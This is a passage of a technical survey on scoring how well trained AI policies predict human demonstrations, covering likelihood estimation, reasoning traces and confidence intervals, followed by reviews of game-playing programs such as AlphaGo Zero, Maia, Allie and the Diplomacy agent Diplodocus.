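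For choices and game moves, scoring per response usually works best, because a move written in three tokens is still one decision. Long texts are easier to compare per byte.

### The prompt format

Chat models use a template, a set of markers that separates the user's words from the model's. An evaluator who wants to describe a policy as people will use it should score it with its own template. Binz and colleagues left the template out because they wanted the best predictions of people, and every model family they tested predicted people better without it, most noticeably Qwen3. A reasonable practice is to use the deployed format for the main result and report the other format alongside it, so that readers can see how much of a drop in the score comes from formatting.

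A policy can also lose likelihood by phrasing its answers differently from people. Suppose a participant in an experiment must press E or R and presses E. A chat model might put 80% of its probability on sentences such as "I would press E", and split the remaining 20% between the bare letters, 60/40 in favour of E. The human response then has a probability of 0.12, which costs 2.12 nats. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, split such a cost exactly into three terms:

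−ln π(response) = −ln π(valid format) − ln π(choice | valid format) − ln π(wording | choice)

In the example, the format term is 1.61 nats, the decision term is 0.51 and the wording term is zero, because each choice has only one spelling. Schaeffer and Koyejo developed this split for correct answers to multiple-choice questions, but the algebra is the same for human answers. When an experiment has a fixed list of options, the evaluator can report the total, the decision term and the probability that the policy puts on valid options. Three quarters of this model's loss comes from wrapping the answer in a sentence, so the total alone would make it look poor at predicting people's choices.

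### Different tokenisers

A policy and its reference policy normally share a tokeniser, so nats per response or per token are enough to compare them. Models from different developers may cut the same text into different numbers of tokens, which makes their per-token scores incomparable. *Byte Language Models* (2026) uses the standard conversion:

bits per byte = (number of tokens / number of bytes) × (cross-entropy per token in nats) / ln 2

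If a model assigns a probability of 0.9 to each token of a 200-token, 700-byte bug fix, its cross-entropy is 0.105 nats per token, or 0.043 bits per byte. A second model that gives the whole fix the same probability but splits it into 250 tokens has a lower cross-entropy per token, 0.084 nats, but the same 0.043 bits per byte.

Schaeffer and Koyejo show that bits per byte depends partly on the tokeniser, although many researchers describe it as independent. They scored untrained models that give every token the same probability, and found that the score still varied with vocabulary size, with a minimum near 24,000 tokens for English web text. At a vocabulary of 200,000, the scores for two published tokenisers differed by 0.88 bits per byte. They also prove that no metric can at once give all untrained models the same score, give identical predictions identical scores, and reserve the best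 score for the true distribution. Bits per byte fails only the first condition. That is the right condition to drop for demonstration likelihood, which concerns the probability of what people wrote, but part of a gap between two model families may come from their tokenisers.

### Actions with zero probability

Language models often run with truncated sampling. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens at each step, and nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a threshold such as 0.95. All other tokens get a probability of zero. One human token outside the set makes the average log-probability minus infinity, and this is likely in long texts. If truncation removes one human token in a thousand, about 18% of 200-token fixes would get a probability of zero.

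Evaluators usually take the probabilities from the full distribution at temperature 1, before any truncation. This scores the trained model rather than the product that samples from it. Evaluators interested in the product can also report the share of demonstrations that its sampling settings rule out.

Another solution is to mix the policy with a uniform distribution over the |A| available actions:

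π′(a) = (1 − ε) π(a) + ε/|A|

Beliaev and colleagues use a mixture of this form to model an imperfect demonstrator, who acts like an expert with some probability and otherwise at random. With 30 legal moves and ε = 0.01, a move that the policy never plays gets a log-likelihood of −8.0 nats, and mixing lowers the log-likelihood of any other move by at most about 0.01 nats. With ε = 0.0001, the move that the policy never plays gets −12.6 nats. If the policy gives zero probability to 5% of human moves, the choice between these two values of ε shifts the average by 0.23 nats, so ε should be reported with any score that relies on mixing.

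Policies that search need more work. Monte Carlo tree search, the method behind AlphaZero, explores possible continuations and normally turns the number of visits to each move into a probability. Jacob and colleagues ran only 50 simulations per position, so the search sometimes never visited the move that the person played. They kept visit counts for playing and for top-1 accuracy. For cross-entropy, they computed the smooth policy that the visit counts approximate, which maximises

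Σ π(a) Q(a) − λ KL(τ ‖ π)

Here Q(a) is the search's estimate of the value of move a, τ is the human-imitating policy that guides the search, and λ sets how closely π follows τ. Setting the derivative to zero gives π(a) = λτ(a)/(α − Q(a)), where the constant α makes the probabilities sum to 1. Every move that has a nonzero probability under τ also has one under π. Jacob and colleagues set λ to the search's exploration constant divided by the square root of the number of visits, so a constant of 2 and 49 visits give a λ of 0.29. With that λ, if a position has two moves and one has a probability of 5% under τ and a value 0.2 below the other's, its probability drops to 3% under π. Raw visit counts might have given it zero. Unvisited moves have no estimated value, so they gave those moves the average value of the visited ones.

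### Continuous actions

A steering angle can take any value in a range, so a driving policy gives it a probability density instead of a probability. Beliaev and colleagues, for example, describe robot actions with a mixture of normal distributions. The likelihood formula still works, but a density can exceed 1, so its logarithm can be positive, and the density's value depends on the units. A normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.01 radians has a peak log-density of 3.69. Expressed in degrees, the same distribution has a peak log-density of −0.36. The difference, ln(180/π) = 4.05 nats, is the same for every policy, so changing units shifts the absolute scores but leaves the differences between policies unchanged.

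Densities also reward excessive precision. If a driver's recorded steering angle is exactly zero in half the data, a policy can raise its score without limit by putting an ever narrower spike at zero. An evaluator can prevent this by dividing the range into bins about as wide as the recorder's resolution and scoring the probability of the bin that contains the recorded angle. The report should state the bin width. A controller that outputs a single angle has no density, so scoring it requires one of the sampling methods below.

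### Models that do not reveal probabilities

Many closed models return text without its probability. *CxMP* (2026), a test of grammatical understanding, reads probabilities directly from open models but, as a workaround, prompts chat models such as GPT-5 to choose the more likely of two sentences, with the labels A and B in random order. The model's choice can differ from its actual probabilities of writing the two sentences, so it cannot replace demonstration likelihood.

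Sampling is a better substitute when people choose from a short list. The obvious method is to sample the policy 100 times, count how often each action appears and take logarithms, but an action with a true probability of 0.5% will be missing from most such samples and produce an infinite loss. *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) avoids logarithms by using the Brier score, where higher is better:

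Brier = 2π(a) − Σ π(x)²

The first term rewards probability on the human action a, and the second penalises concentrating probability on a few actions. Like the likelihood score, this score is highest on average only if the policy chooses each action as often as humans do. Two independent samples from the policy, x₁ and x₂, are enough for an unbiased estimate. The estimate adds 1 for each sample that matches the human action and subtracts 1 if the samples match each other. An estimate from a single pair is very noisy, but averaging over many demonstrations reduces the noise.

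Across training checkpoints of ordinary language models, a version of this score correlated with cross-entropy at −0.966. The agreement may be weaker after reinforcement learning, because the Brier score is bounded. In the earlier example of people who choose A 60% of the time, the expected Brier score is 0.52 for a perfect policy, 0.22 for a 99/1 policy and 0.20 for one that always picks A. The last two policies have cross-entropies of 1.85 nats and infinity, so the Brier score is of little use to an evaluator who worries about rare human actions.

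The estimator also fails on long texts, because neither sample will match a human bug fix character for character. *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* therefore scores runs of one to four tokens. This requires an interface that lets the evaluator start the model from any point in the human text.

Numerical responses need a measure that gives credit for near misses. The energy score, which the same work uses for training, is E|x₁ − x₂| − 2E|x − a|, where the x's are samples from the policy and a is the human value. It rewards samples that land close to the human value and penalises a policy whose samples are all alike. It works with one human response per situation. If many people have answered the same question, the evaluator can compare whole distributions, as *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026) does for ratings of how likely an inference is. That paper uses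 the Wasserstein distance, the average distance that ratings would have to move to turn one distribution into the other, and compares groups of people with each other as a baseline. Pooling the outputs of all the models improved the match with human ratings, but groups of people still matched each other better.

### Policies that reason before they answer

Many language models now write a reasoning trace, a stretch of working, before they answer. People leave no such record. The human fixes in the data of Damani and colleagues contain only the finished code, so the researchers removed the model's thinking before comparing its fixes with human ones. Likelihood cannot discard the trace so easily, because the probability of the answer depends on it. For a trace z, the policy's probability of the human answer a is

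π(a | s) = Σ π(z | s) π(a | s, z)

This is the average of the answer's probability over the traces that the policy would write. To estimate its logarithm, an evaluator

1. samples n traces from the policy at temperature 1, without showing it the human answer;
2. ends each trace and adds the words that normally introduce an answer;
3. reads off the probability of the human answer after each trace;
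4. averages the n probabilities and takes the logarithm of the average.

For the second step, *Rethinking Reasoning with MDLMs* (2025) appends "The answer is" and an opening answer box to a mathematical trace, then sums the log-probabilities of the reference answer's tokens in a single pass through the model. It generates one trace per problem, always picking the most probable next token. That is enough for its purpose, but a likelihood estimate needs randomly sampled traces. Leaving the trace empty is faster still, but it scores the model answering without reasoning, which is not how the policy is used in practice.

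Reading the probability directly in the third step is better than sampling answers and counting matches because it adds no sampling noise. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) points out that this advantage can disappear when many strings count as correct, but that rarely applies here because a human demonstration is a single string.

In the fourth step, the order of averaging and taking the logarithm matters a great deal. If the policy gives the human answer a probability of 0.9 after one trace in ten and 0.001 after the rest, the average probability is 0.0909, and its logarithm is −2.40. Averaging the logarithms instead gives 0.1 × ln 0.9 + 0.9 × ln 0.001 = −6.23, which is 3.83 nats lower. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) identifies this gap as the KL divergence from the policy's distribution over traces to the same distribution conditioned on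 the human answer. The gap is zero only if the answer has the same probability after every trace.

With few traces, the estimate is too low on average even if the evaluator does everything in the right order. With one trace, the logarithm of the average is just the logarithm, so the expected result is −6.23 again. Tang and colleagues note that the expected estimate rises towards the true value as n grows. In the example, it does so slowly:

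| Traces per demonstration | Expected estimate (nats) | Chance that no trace leads to the human answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6.23 | 90% |
| 4 | −5.01 | 66% |
| 10 | −3.76 | 35% |
| 32 | −2.64 | 3% |
| 100 | −2.45 | less than 0.01% |
| Exact value | −2.40 | |

Adding more demonstrations does not reduce the error, because it has the same sign every time. The error also does not cancel when comparing policies, because the bias is almost zero for a policy whose traces all agree and large for one whose traces disagree.

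Kwiatkowski and colleagues trained models with 3 billion parameters to reason about mathematics and measured the log-probability of short reference answers. These are correct answers rather than records of behaviour, but the estimation problem is the same. Using 32 traces instead of 1 raised the score from −1.97 to −1.32 nats per token for a Llama model trained to raise the probability of the reference answer, but only from −0.79 to −0.68 for one trained to raise the log-probability. The gap between the two policies shrank by almost half, from 1.18 nats per token to 0.64.

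The bias can hide whether training raised or lowered the likelihood. On a harder set of problems, reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward raised a Qwen model's success rate from 14% to 38%, while its single-trace score fell from −2.57 to −3.55. With 32 traces, the trained model scored −2.38. Kwiatkowski and colleagues do not report a 32-trace score for the starting model, so it is unclear whether training lowered the likelihood. The trained model still scored far below a behaviourally cloned model, which answered without a trace and scored −0.76.

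More traces take more computing. At 450 tokens per trace, sampling 32 traces for each of 500 bug fixes means generating 7.2 million tokens, whereas a policy that answers directly needs only 500 passes over existing text. Kwiatkowski and colleagues computed the 32-trace score less often than the single-trace one during training. *ML-PWS* (2025), which estimates the likelihood of experimental time series, reduces the same bias by computing the estimate at several sample sizes n, plotting it against 1/n and extending the line to 1/n = 0. In the example above, extending the line through the results for 32 and 100 traces gives −2.35, close to the exact −2.40, while the line through the results for 4 and 10 traces gives −2.92. Extrapolation improves the estimate only if the sample already includes some of the useful traces.

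One can also sample traces from a second model that has seen the human answer, and weight each by π(z | s)/q(z | s, a), where q is the second model's probability of writing that trace. The weighted average is still an unbiased estimate of the answer's probability, and it takes far fewer samples to find useful traces. Tang and colleagues avoid this in training because a good second model takes a lot of resources to build. The weights can also vary so much that one trace dominates the average.

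For answers from a short list, the Brier score avoids the problem. If the policy writes a fresh trace for each sampled answer, the answers are samples from π(a | s), so the two-sample estimate remains unbiased.

### What to compare the score with

A cross-entropy of 1.3 nats is hard to interpret without a baseline. The most useful baseline is the reference policy's score on the same demonstrations, because the difference isolates the effect of reinforcement learning. A behaviourally cloned policy, trained on demonstrations from the same population, shows how well a model of that size can predict these people. If the cloned policy answers directly and the reinforcement-learned policy reasons first, the evaluator needs to sample enough reasoning traces to keep estimation bias from deciding the comparison. Top-1 accuracy helps to distinguish a policy that prefers the wrong actions from one that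 is overconfident.

If many people faced the same situation, the human floor can be estimated by computing the entropy of how often they chose each action. This estimate is too low on average, because a small group shows less variety than the population. For example, if five people answer a question that splits the population 60/40, the estimate averages 0.556 nats, while the true entropy is 0.673. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) estimates entropy from five sampled model answers and reduces this bias with the Miller–Madow correction, which adds (K − 1)/(2m) for K distinct answers among m responses. In the 60/40 example, the correction raises the average to 0.647.

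Using the choice frequencies of one half of the people to predict the other half gives an upper limit on the floor, since no prediction can beat the floor on average. Zero counts need the same treatment as in any other policy. If each situation occurs only once, as with most bug fixes and middle-game chess positions, the only upper limit available is the lowest cross-entropy that any model has reached.

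### Confidence intervals

Demonstrations from one person resemble each other. A player with unusual habits may be hard to predict in every game, so 100 moves by one player carry less information than single moves by 100 players. Miller, in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), gives a standard error that allows for such clusters:

SE² = SE₀² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

SE₀ is the ordinary standard error, s is the score of one demonstration, s̄ is the average score over all n demonstrations, and the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different demonstrations by the same person. Suppose 100 players each contribute 100 moves, and the log-probabilities have a standard deviation of 1.5 nats. The ordinary standard error is 0.015, but a correlation of only 0.05 between moves by the same player raises the standard error to 0.037. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language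 Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical language-model evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

Comparing two policies on the same demonstrations recovers much of the lost precision. For each demonstration, the evaluator subtracts one policy's log-probability from the other's, then computes the standard error of these differences. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) explains that this paired error is smaller whenever the same items are hard for both models. If the two policies' scores have equal spread and a correlation of 0.9, pairing cuts the standard error to less than a third of its unpaired value.

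A bootstrap combines both ideas without a formula. The evaluator draws people at random with replacement until the sample has as many people as the original, includes all the demonstrations of each person drawn, and computes the average difference between the policies. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, resamples whole clusters this way, and its documentation warns against counting repeated samples for one question as independent observations. Likewise, 32 reasoning traces for one human answer count as one demonstration. If problems also repeat, as they do in the bug-fixing data, the evaluator can run one bootstrap over people and another over problems, and report the wider interval.

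None of these intervals accounts for the variation between random seeds that Ziegler and colleagues found, so a claim about a training method, rather than about one trained policy, needs several training runs with different seeds.

### A specimen report

The numbers in this table are invented, for a card game in which the player always has eight options. After rushed moves are removed, the test set contains 20,000 decisions by 200 players whose games were not used for training. Scores are per decision, using probabilities from the full distribution at temperature 1. The intervals come from a bootstrap over players.

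| Policy (invented data) | Win rate | Cross-entropy (nats per decision) | Difference from reference (95% interval) | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 9% | 2.08 | +0.87 (0.83 to 0.91) | 13% |
| Reference policy | 48% | 1.21 | – | 56% |
| Behavioural cloning on 2,000 other players | 50% | 1.12 | −0.09 (−0.11 to −0.07) | 58% |
| After reinforcement learning | 71% | 1.46 | +0.25 (0.21 to 0.29) | 55% |
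| Human floor, estimated | – | 0.98 to 1.08 | – | – |

Reinforcement learning raised the win rate by 23 percentage points and lowered the log-likelihood of the demonstrations by 0.25 nats. Subtracting the floor gives a forward KL of 0.13–0.23 nats for the reference policy and 0.38–0.48 nats after training. Top-1 accuracy fell by only one point, so the policy still ranks the most popular move first about as often as before. Much of the drop in likelihood may therefore come from overconfidence, which the evaluator can check by refitting the temperature.

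## Board and card games: playing strength against prediction of human moves

Games are convenient for comparing the two scores because the rules define the reward exactly and websites store millions of moves by players of known skill. Programs that learn only by playing themselves predict people's moves worse than behaviourally cloned networks do, even when they play far better. Adding a limited amount of search to a cloned policy can improve both its playing strength and its predictions of human moves. Most of this research reports top-1 accuracy, and few experiments also measure likelihood.

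### Learning from self-play alone

*Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (*Nature*, 2017) introduced AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go from the rules alone. Its neural network takes a board position and outputs a probability for every move and an estimate of who will win. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues had the program play itself, with 1,600 simulations of Monte Carlo tree search before each move. The search usually found better moves than the network alone would have chosen. Training then shifted the network's probabilities towards the search's choices, and the improved network guided the next games. The loss for the move probabilities is a cross-entropy, but its targets come from the program's own play, so nothing pulled the network towards human play.

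Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to predict moves in a database of amateur games. The self-taught player beat the player built on this network within 24 hours of training. After 72 hours, it won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. However, the network trained on human games predicted 54.3% of moves in professional games, while the self-taught network predicted 49.0%. A larger self-taught network reached 51.3% after 40 days of training.

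A gap of about five points is small for such a difference in strength. Strong players often agree on the best move, which is probably why a program that had never seen a human game still chose the professional's move about half the time. But the comparison may understate the divergence, because the cloned network had learned from amateur games. Jacob and colleagues trained a network on professional games, and it predicted 57.8% of the moves in another set of professional games. They also tested networks from KataGo, a leading open-source Go program, which predicted only 35% to 43%.

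During training, AlphaGo Zero discovered several joseki, the corner sequences that professionals play. After 47 hours, it most often played the 3-3 invasion, which is also common among professionals, but it later came to prefer a new variation. The self-taught network predicted professionals' next moves less accurately than the cloned network, but it was better at predicting the winner from positions in their games, with a mean squared error of 0.177 against 0.207.

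Silver and colleagues report no likelihoods, and accuracy only loosely constrains them. If the person's move is not the policy's most probable move, the policy gives it a probability of at most one half. A policy with accuracy α therefore has a cross-entropy of at least (1 − α) ln 2, which is 0.35 nats for the self-taught network and 0.32 for the cloned one. These lower bounds are far below the 1.39 nats that Jacob and colleagues measured for their own cloned Go network, and accuracy sets no upper bound. A network trained to imitate a deep search is probably more confident than one trained to imitate many different people, so the gap in likelihood may be wider than the gap in accuracy suggests.

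In *DouZero*, Zha, Xie and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play DouDizhu, a Chinese card game in which two players team up against a third, and the first player to get rid of all their cards wins for their side. The agent plays against itself and trains a network to predict the final result from the situation and the cards it chooses to play. It plays the cards with the best predicted result, though during training it chooses randomly 1% of the time. Throughout training, Zha and colleagues tracked how often its choices matched those of people in the top league of a mobile app. They also trained a cloned agent on about 226,000 of these people's matches.

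DouZero's accuracy at predicting human moves rose for the first five days and then fell sharply, while its points score against the cloned agent kept improving. The cloned agent's accuracy was 84.2%. DouZero overtook it in points after two days, so for about three days DouZero was the better player and still becoming more human-like. A likely reason is that the cloned agent was weaker than the experts it had learned from, as often happens in other games. The rise and fall in accuracy resembles what the formula for a penalised policy predicts, but the formula does not strictly apply, because DouZero had no penalty and started from random play.

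The choice of reward also affects how human a program looks. In DouDizhu, playing a combination called a bomb doubles the stakes. Zha and colleagues trained one version of DouZero to maximize wins and another to maximize points. The first version played bombs aggressively, even in games it went on to lose, because the stakes did not affect its reward, while the second was cautious with them. They used the points version for the comparison because the app scored people by points. With the other version, part of the mismatch would have come from a difference in goals. Evaluators should check for such differences before attributing a low score to reinforcement learning. They would also need an extra step to compute DouZero's likelihood, because it outputs predicted results rather than probabilities.

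### Chess programs and human ratings

In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) tested whether weaker chess programs play more like weaker people. They used games from Lichess, a chess site where player ratings average about 1525, to build nine test sets of about 500,000 positions each, one for every 100-point rating band from 1100 to 1900.

Chess sites often make Stockfish, a very strong conventional engine, easier to beat by limiting how many moves ahead it searches. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg tried limits from 1 to 15 and found that Stockfish matched between 33% and 41% of human moves. Every version predicted strong players better than weak ones. The deepest search was among the best predictors at almost every level, even for players it would easily beat. Limiting the depth therefore makes Stockfish lose more often without making it play like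 weaker players.

Stopping self-play training early produces weaker versions of Leela, an open-source program based on the same method as AlphaGo Zero. Leela's best accuracy at predicting human moves on any test set rose from 26% for an early version to 46% for the strongest one. In this range, Leela predicted people better as its play improved, even though it never saw a human game. But no version resembled players of a particular level. One version, rated 2700 on Leela's own scale, matched about 40% of moves whether the players were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900.

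McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg then built Maia, a set of nine networks that use Leela's design, each trained on 12 million human games from a single rating band. Accuracy ranged from 46%, when the network for the highest band predicted the lowest-rated players' moves, to almost 53%. Each network was most accurate for players near its training band and less accurate for players further away in either direction. Accuracy usually peaked one band above the training band. This may be because people make different mistakes, so the most common move in a position is often better than a typical player's move.

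Maia also predicted people's blunders better than Leela did. These mistakes are partly predictable, but training a program only to win doesn't reward it for learning them. When McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg added a tree search of only 10 simulations to Maia, its prediction accuracy fell by 5 to 10 percentage points, so they left search out.

### Search guided by a cloned policy

Jacob and colleagues later added search to the same Maia networks and found that it improved accuracy if the cloned policy had enough influence. At each step, their search explores the move with the highest value of

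Q(a) + c τ(a) √N / (n(a) + 1)

Here Q(a) is the current estimate of the move's value, τ(a) is its probability under the cloned policy, n(a) is the number of times the search has tried it, and N is the total number of tries in that position. The constant c sets the weight given to the cloned policy. Suppose the search has made 16 tries, including 12 of move A and 3 of move B. Move A has a probability of 0.5 and a value of 0.1, while B has a probability of 0.1 and a value of 0.3. With c = 5, A scores 0.87 and B scores 0.80, so the search tries A again because people prefer it. With c = 2, A scores 0.41 and B scores 0.50, so the search tries B, which has the higher estimated value.

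The table gives results for Maia1900, which imitates chess players rated 1900 to 1999, and for the network that imitates professional Go players. The search used 50 simulations per move. The win rate is for each network with search against the same network without it, and draws count as half a win.

| c | Chess: win rate | Accuracy | Cross-entropy (nats) | Go: win rate | Accuracy | Cross-entropy (nats) |
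|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | – | 53.2% | 1.440 | – | 57.8% | 1.388 |
| 10 | 72.2% | 53.6% | 1.429 | 73.2% | 58.1% | 1.362 |
| 5 | 79.5% | 54.0% | 1.422 | 80.5% | 58.3% | 1.359 |
| 2 | 88.0% | 54.3% | 1.418 | 87.6% | 58.5% | 1.362 |
| 1 | 92.2% | 53.8% | 1.443 | 94.6% | 58.1% | 1.391 |
| 0.5 | 94.4% | 52.4% | 1.529 | 96.4% | 57.1% | 1.478 |

At c = 2, search improved all three measures in both games. The chess win rate of 88% corresponds to an advantage of about 350 rating points. At c = 0.5, where the value estimates dominated, the programs won even more often but predicted human moves less well than the networks did without search.

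The two measures of human-likeness, accuracy and likelihood, fall at different rates. At c = 1, accuracy was still above its starting level in both games, but the gain in likelihood was gone. At c = 0.5 in chess, accuracy was only 0.8 points below its starting level, less than the 1.1 points that search had gained at its best, but cross-entropy was 0.089 nats above its starting level, four times the largest gain. Accuracy alone would therefore understate how much human-likeness is lost at the strongest settings. The cross-entropies come from the smooth version of the search policy and the win rates from play by visit counts, so these columns describe slightly different policies.

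Search's higher win rate could have come partly from sharpening, since a network that samples its moves will sometimes choose a bad one. Jacob and colleagues checked this by lowering the sampling temperature to 0.3, which makes both players choose their preferred moves more often. Search with c = 2 still won 86% of chess games, so sharpening explains little of its advantage.

People plan ahead, and a network that picks a move in one pass imitates their planning imperfectly. If search supplies the missing planning, it should help most in predicting people who plan more, and Jacob and colleagues found that it does. The best setting raised accuracy by 0.2 points for players rated 1100, 0.5 for those rated 1500 and 1.1 for those rated 1900. For the 1900 group, the gain grew from 0.8 points in three-minute games to about 2 points in the slowest games. These gains also fit the theoretical condition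 for likelihood to rise with reward, because Maia1900 plays well below the level of the people it imitates.

Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, used one network for all ratings instead of a separate one for each rating band. Their program, Allie, is a language-model-style network with 355 million parameters, trained on 91 million online games. It takes the players' ratings and the moves so far, and predicts the next move, how long a person would think about it and who will win. Allie predicted 55.7% of human moves correctly, compared with 51.6% for the Maia network closest to each player's rating.

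Allie's search runs more simulations in positions where the network predicts that a person would think longer, with an average of 50 per move. Zhang and colleagues tested several versions of Allie in 7,483 games against 2,412 people on Lichess.

| Version of Allie | Move-matching accuracy | Estimated rating against players rated 2500 | Average gap from opponents' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 55.7% | 2136 | 127 |
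| 50 simulations for every move | 55.9% | 2318 | 80 |
| Simulations in proportion to thinking time | 55.9% | 2528 | 49 |

The two versions of Allie with search predicted human moves equally accurately, although their estimated ratings against the strongest opponents differed by 210 points. Accuracy is averaged over all positions, so it can miss differences in the few that decide a game. The people who played Allie knew they were facing a program, so their comments on how human it felt are weaker evidence than the move data. Several complained that Allie blundered late in the game, although it predicted human moves most accurately there.

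Another version of Allie, without search, always played the move the network gave the highest probability for a player rated 2500. Its estimated rating against opponents of that level was 2260, 124 points higher than that of the version that sampled its moves. Always playing the most probable move leaves top-1 accuracy unchanged but lowers the log-likelihood of the demonstrations to minus infinity. Zhang and colleagues, like McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, report accuracy but not likelihood.

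### Why cooperation changes the problem

In chess and Go, one player's gain is the other's loss. In such games, self-play can in principle find a strategy that does not lose on average against anyone, so a program can win without playing like a person. This guarantee no longer holds when players need each other's help. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) compares the problem to language, since two programs that learn to communicate only with each other would almost certainly not end up speaking English.

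Suppose two players choose between conventions A and B and succeed only if they choose the same one, and that 90% of people choose A. Self-play may settle on B, because two copies that both choose B always succeed, but this policy succeeds with only 10% of human partners. A perfect clone of the human population chooses A 90% of the time and succeeds in 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of games with people. A policy that always chooses A succeeds in 90%, although its log-likelihood on human demonstrations is minus infinity because it gives B zero probability. In cooperative games, it therefore helps to predict people and follow their conventions, but the best policy for playing with them can differ from an exact imitation of them.

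Diplomacy is a harder test of the same kind. Seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and the first to control 18 wins. All players write orders for their units in secret and reveal them at the same time. A unit can support another player's attack, but the support is wasted unless that player orders the same attack in the same turn. In the no-press version, players cannot talk, so they must infer each other's plans from their moves.

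If nobody wins outright, each player's number of centres is squared, then divided by the sum of all the players' squared counts to give their score. A player with 10 centres, facing six players with four each, scores 100/196, or 51%. Seven equally good players would average 14.3%.

### Searching for an equilibrium near human play

Tree search of the kind used in chess does not work for simultaneous moves, because the best orders depend on what the others are ordering at that moment. Jacob and colleagues adapted Hedge, an algorithm that lets all players adjust to each other over many rounds. Their version, piKL-Hedge, adds a penalty for moving away from an anchor policy, in this case a network that had cloned human Diplomacy players. On each turn of the game, the program

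1. uses the anchor policy to propose up to 30 likely actions for each player, where an action is a complete set of orders for that player's units;
2. draws one action for each player from that player's current policy;
3. estimates, with a second network, what each proposed action would have earned against the actions drawn for the other players, and updates the action's average value Q(a);
4. recalculates every player's policy from these averages, and returns to step 2;
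5. after 512 rounds, averages the policies over the rounds and draws its own orders from the result.

In the notation of Bakhtin and colleagues, the formula in step 4 is

π(a) ∝ exp{[Q(a) + λ ln τ(a)] / (κ + λ)}

where τ is the anchor policy, λ is the strength of the penalty and κ is a temperature that shrinks as the rounds go on. Once κ is negligible, the policy is proportional to τ(a) exp(Q(a)/λ). This is the exponentially tilted policy from reinforcement learning with a reverse-KL penalty, with λ in place of β. The difference is that Q(a) keeps changing as the other players adjust, so the program has to repeat the calculation.

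The program's choices can be very sensitive to λ. Suppose people choose move X 70% of the time and move Y 30% of the time, and Y would score 0.05 more than X. With λ = 0.1, the program chooses Y 41% of the time. With λ = 0.01, it chooses Y 98% of the time. The right λ depends on the units of the reward, so a value that works in one game is of little help in choosing one for another.

Jacob and colleagues played one copy of piKL-Hedge against six copies of the cloned policy, in 700 games for each value of λ.

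| λ | Average score | 
|---|---|
| Cloned policy, no search | 14.3% |
| 0.1 | 21.1% |
| 0.01 | 44.2% |
| 0.001 | 52.7% |
| 0.0001 | 49.7% |
| 0.00001 | 46.9% |
| Hedge without a penalty | 46.5% |

The standard errors of the search results are 1.4 to 1.7 points. At λ = 0.1, piKL-Hedge predicted human orders about as well as the cloned policy did, in both accuracy and likelihood (measured by cross-entropy), and earned at least 1.4 times its score. Unlike search in chess and Go, it did not clearly predict people better than the cloned policy.

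At λ = 0.001, piKL-Hedge beat unpenalised search on both measures, and its accuracy was about 6 points higher. A mild penalty therefore improved play against human-like opponents, perhaps because the program predicted their orders better. The advantage was smaller in a mixed group of eight programs, where piKL-Hedge scored 32.9% and a similar search without a penalty scored 31.3%.

Policies from self-play were much worse at predicting people. DORA, which started from random play and used no human data, had an accuracy of 29.1%. HumanDNVI-NPU started from policy and value networks trained on human data and updated only the value network during self-play, to limit drift from human conventions. Its accuracy was 37.8%. Jacob and colleagues report only accuracy for these two agents, so the loss in likelihood is unknown.

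Hanabi is a fully cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other hints. Jacob and colleagues trained a model to imitate human players using about 236,000 online games, then added search with the same kind of penalty. With search, the program predicted human moves as well as before or slightly better, and it scored much higher when playing with itself. Those scores do not show how well it would play with people.

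### Diplodocus and the tournament with people

Bakhtin and colleagues extended the penalty from search to training. They started from DORA's training method, which computes an equilibrium on every turn of its self-play games. One network learns to predict the equilibrium actions, another learns to predict the value of the resulting positions, and both guide the equilibrium search in later games. Bakhtin and colleagues replaced the equilibrium search in this loop with a variant of piKL-Hedge and held the anchor policy fixed throughout training.

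In the new variant, the program draws a value of λ for each player in every round instead of using a single number, so its model of the population includes both people who stick closely to common play and people who calculate more. The resulting agent, Diplodocus, uses this mixture to predict other players but chooses its own orders with a very weak penalty of λ = 0.0001. It uses a stronger penalty only on the first turn, to make its openings more varied and closer to human openings. Bakhtin and colleagues trained two versions, Diplodocus-High with λ values of 0.01 and 0.1 and Diplodocus-Low with values of 0.0001 and 0.1.

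They then organised a tournament of 200 games with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had one program and six people, all anonymous. The people knew that one player was a program but not which one. Four programs played 50 games each. The ranking in the table covers the 43 participants who played at least five games, and uses ratings that adjust for the strength of the opponents and the starting position.

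| Participant | Rank | Average score | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 1 | 27% ± 4 | 50 |
| Highest-ranked person | 2 | 25% ± 6 | 13 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 3 | 26% ± 4 | 50 |
| BRBot | 6 | 23% ± 4 | 50 |
| DORA | 32 | 13% ± 3 | 50 |

The standard errors are too large to establish that Diplodocus is better than the best people, and Bakhtin and colleagues do not claim that it is. The contractor who ran the tournament also ended about 80 early games sooner than the rules specified. The 14-point gap between Diplodocus-High and DORA is much clearer, at nearly three standard errors. DORA's training method had produced superhuman play in a two-player version of Diplomacy, so DORA probably ranked low here more because it fits poorly with human partners than because it is weak at the game in general.

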